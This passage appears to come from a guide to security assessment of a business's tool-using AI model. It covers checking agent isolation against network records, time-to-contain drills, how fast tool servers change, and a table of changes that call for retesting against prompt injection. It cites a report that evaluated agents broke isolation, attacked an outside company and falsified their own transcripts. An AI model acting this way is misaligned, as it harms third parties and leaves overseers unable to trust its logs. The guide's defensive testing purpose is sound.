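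These outside records are especially useful because an agent's own log may be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, attacked an outside company's systems and falsified parts of some of their own transcripts. An isolation setting in a configuration file therefore doesn't prove that agents are isolated. The assessor needs to test it by trying to connect from inside the sandbox and then checking the network record.

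The assessor can automate most of the comparison with fixed rules, such as an alert for any recipient who isn't a customer. When a model has to judge whether an action broke the policy, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that people check 10% to 20% of its verdicts, spread across the different attack types.

The same logs can show how quickly the owner would stop an attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this time to contain, counted from the start of an incident until an automatic switch or a person halts it. The shop could measure it with a harmless drill on its test copy, such as a request that makes the assistant repeat one lookup endlessly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise reporting the slowest responses as well as the median, since a drill at three in the morning may go very differently from one at noon.

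### When to draw a new map

Tool servers can appear and disappear within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for them in July and confirmed 464 in one run. The next run, three days later, found 296, including 25 that hadn't appeared in the first. It didn't find 193 (41.6%) of the original 464. Some of those may have been offline only briefly, and a company's own servers are probably more stable. But an owner who depends on somebody else's server shouldn't assume that last month's entry is still correct.

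Some changes add or remove edges, while others leave the graph as it is but make the test results out of date.

| Change | Graph | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or a new parameter on an old one | Add its edges and list the new pairs | Test the new paths |
| New input, such as file uploads | Add the source and pair it with every action | Test from that source |
| New credential or wider permissions | Update the effective permission and any new edges | Retest the tools that use it |
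| New model, or a new fallback model | Same edges, unless the model runs its own tools | Repeat all tests in which the model makes the decision |
| New system prompt | Usually the same | Repeat the same tests |
| Changed tool description | Same, unless the parameters or the code also changed | Read the changes, then retest |
| Updated library or tool server | Check its access and the addresses it contacts | Retest the tools that depend on it |
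| Removed tool or input | Delete its edges, then check memory for text it left behind | Confirm that the harness rejects calls to it |

Replacing the model is the change most likely to mislead an owner, because the graph looks the same afterward. Results showing how often the old model followed an injection or, as in SudoBench, accepted a false header as real don't apply to the new one, though test results for checks in ordinary code still do.

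A program can check for many of these changes daily by comparing the manifest, the prompt hash, the lock file and the accounts' permissions with the approved copies. It can't detect a new assistant that nobody registered, so the shop needs to repeat its search for those on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, even if nothing on its list has changed.
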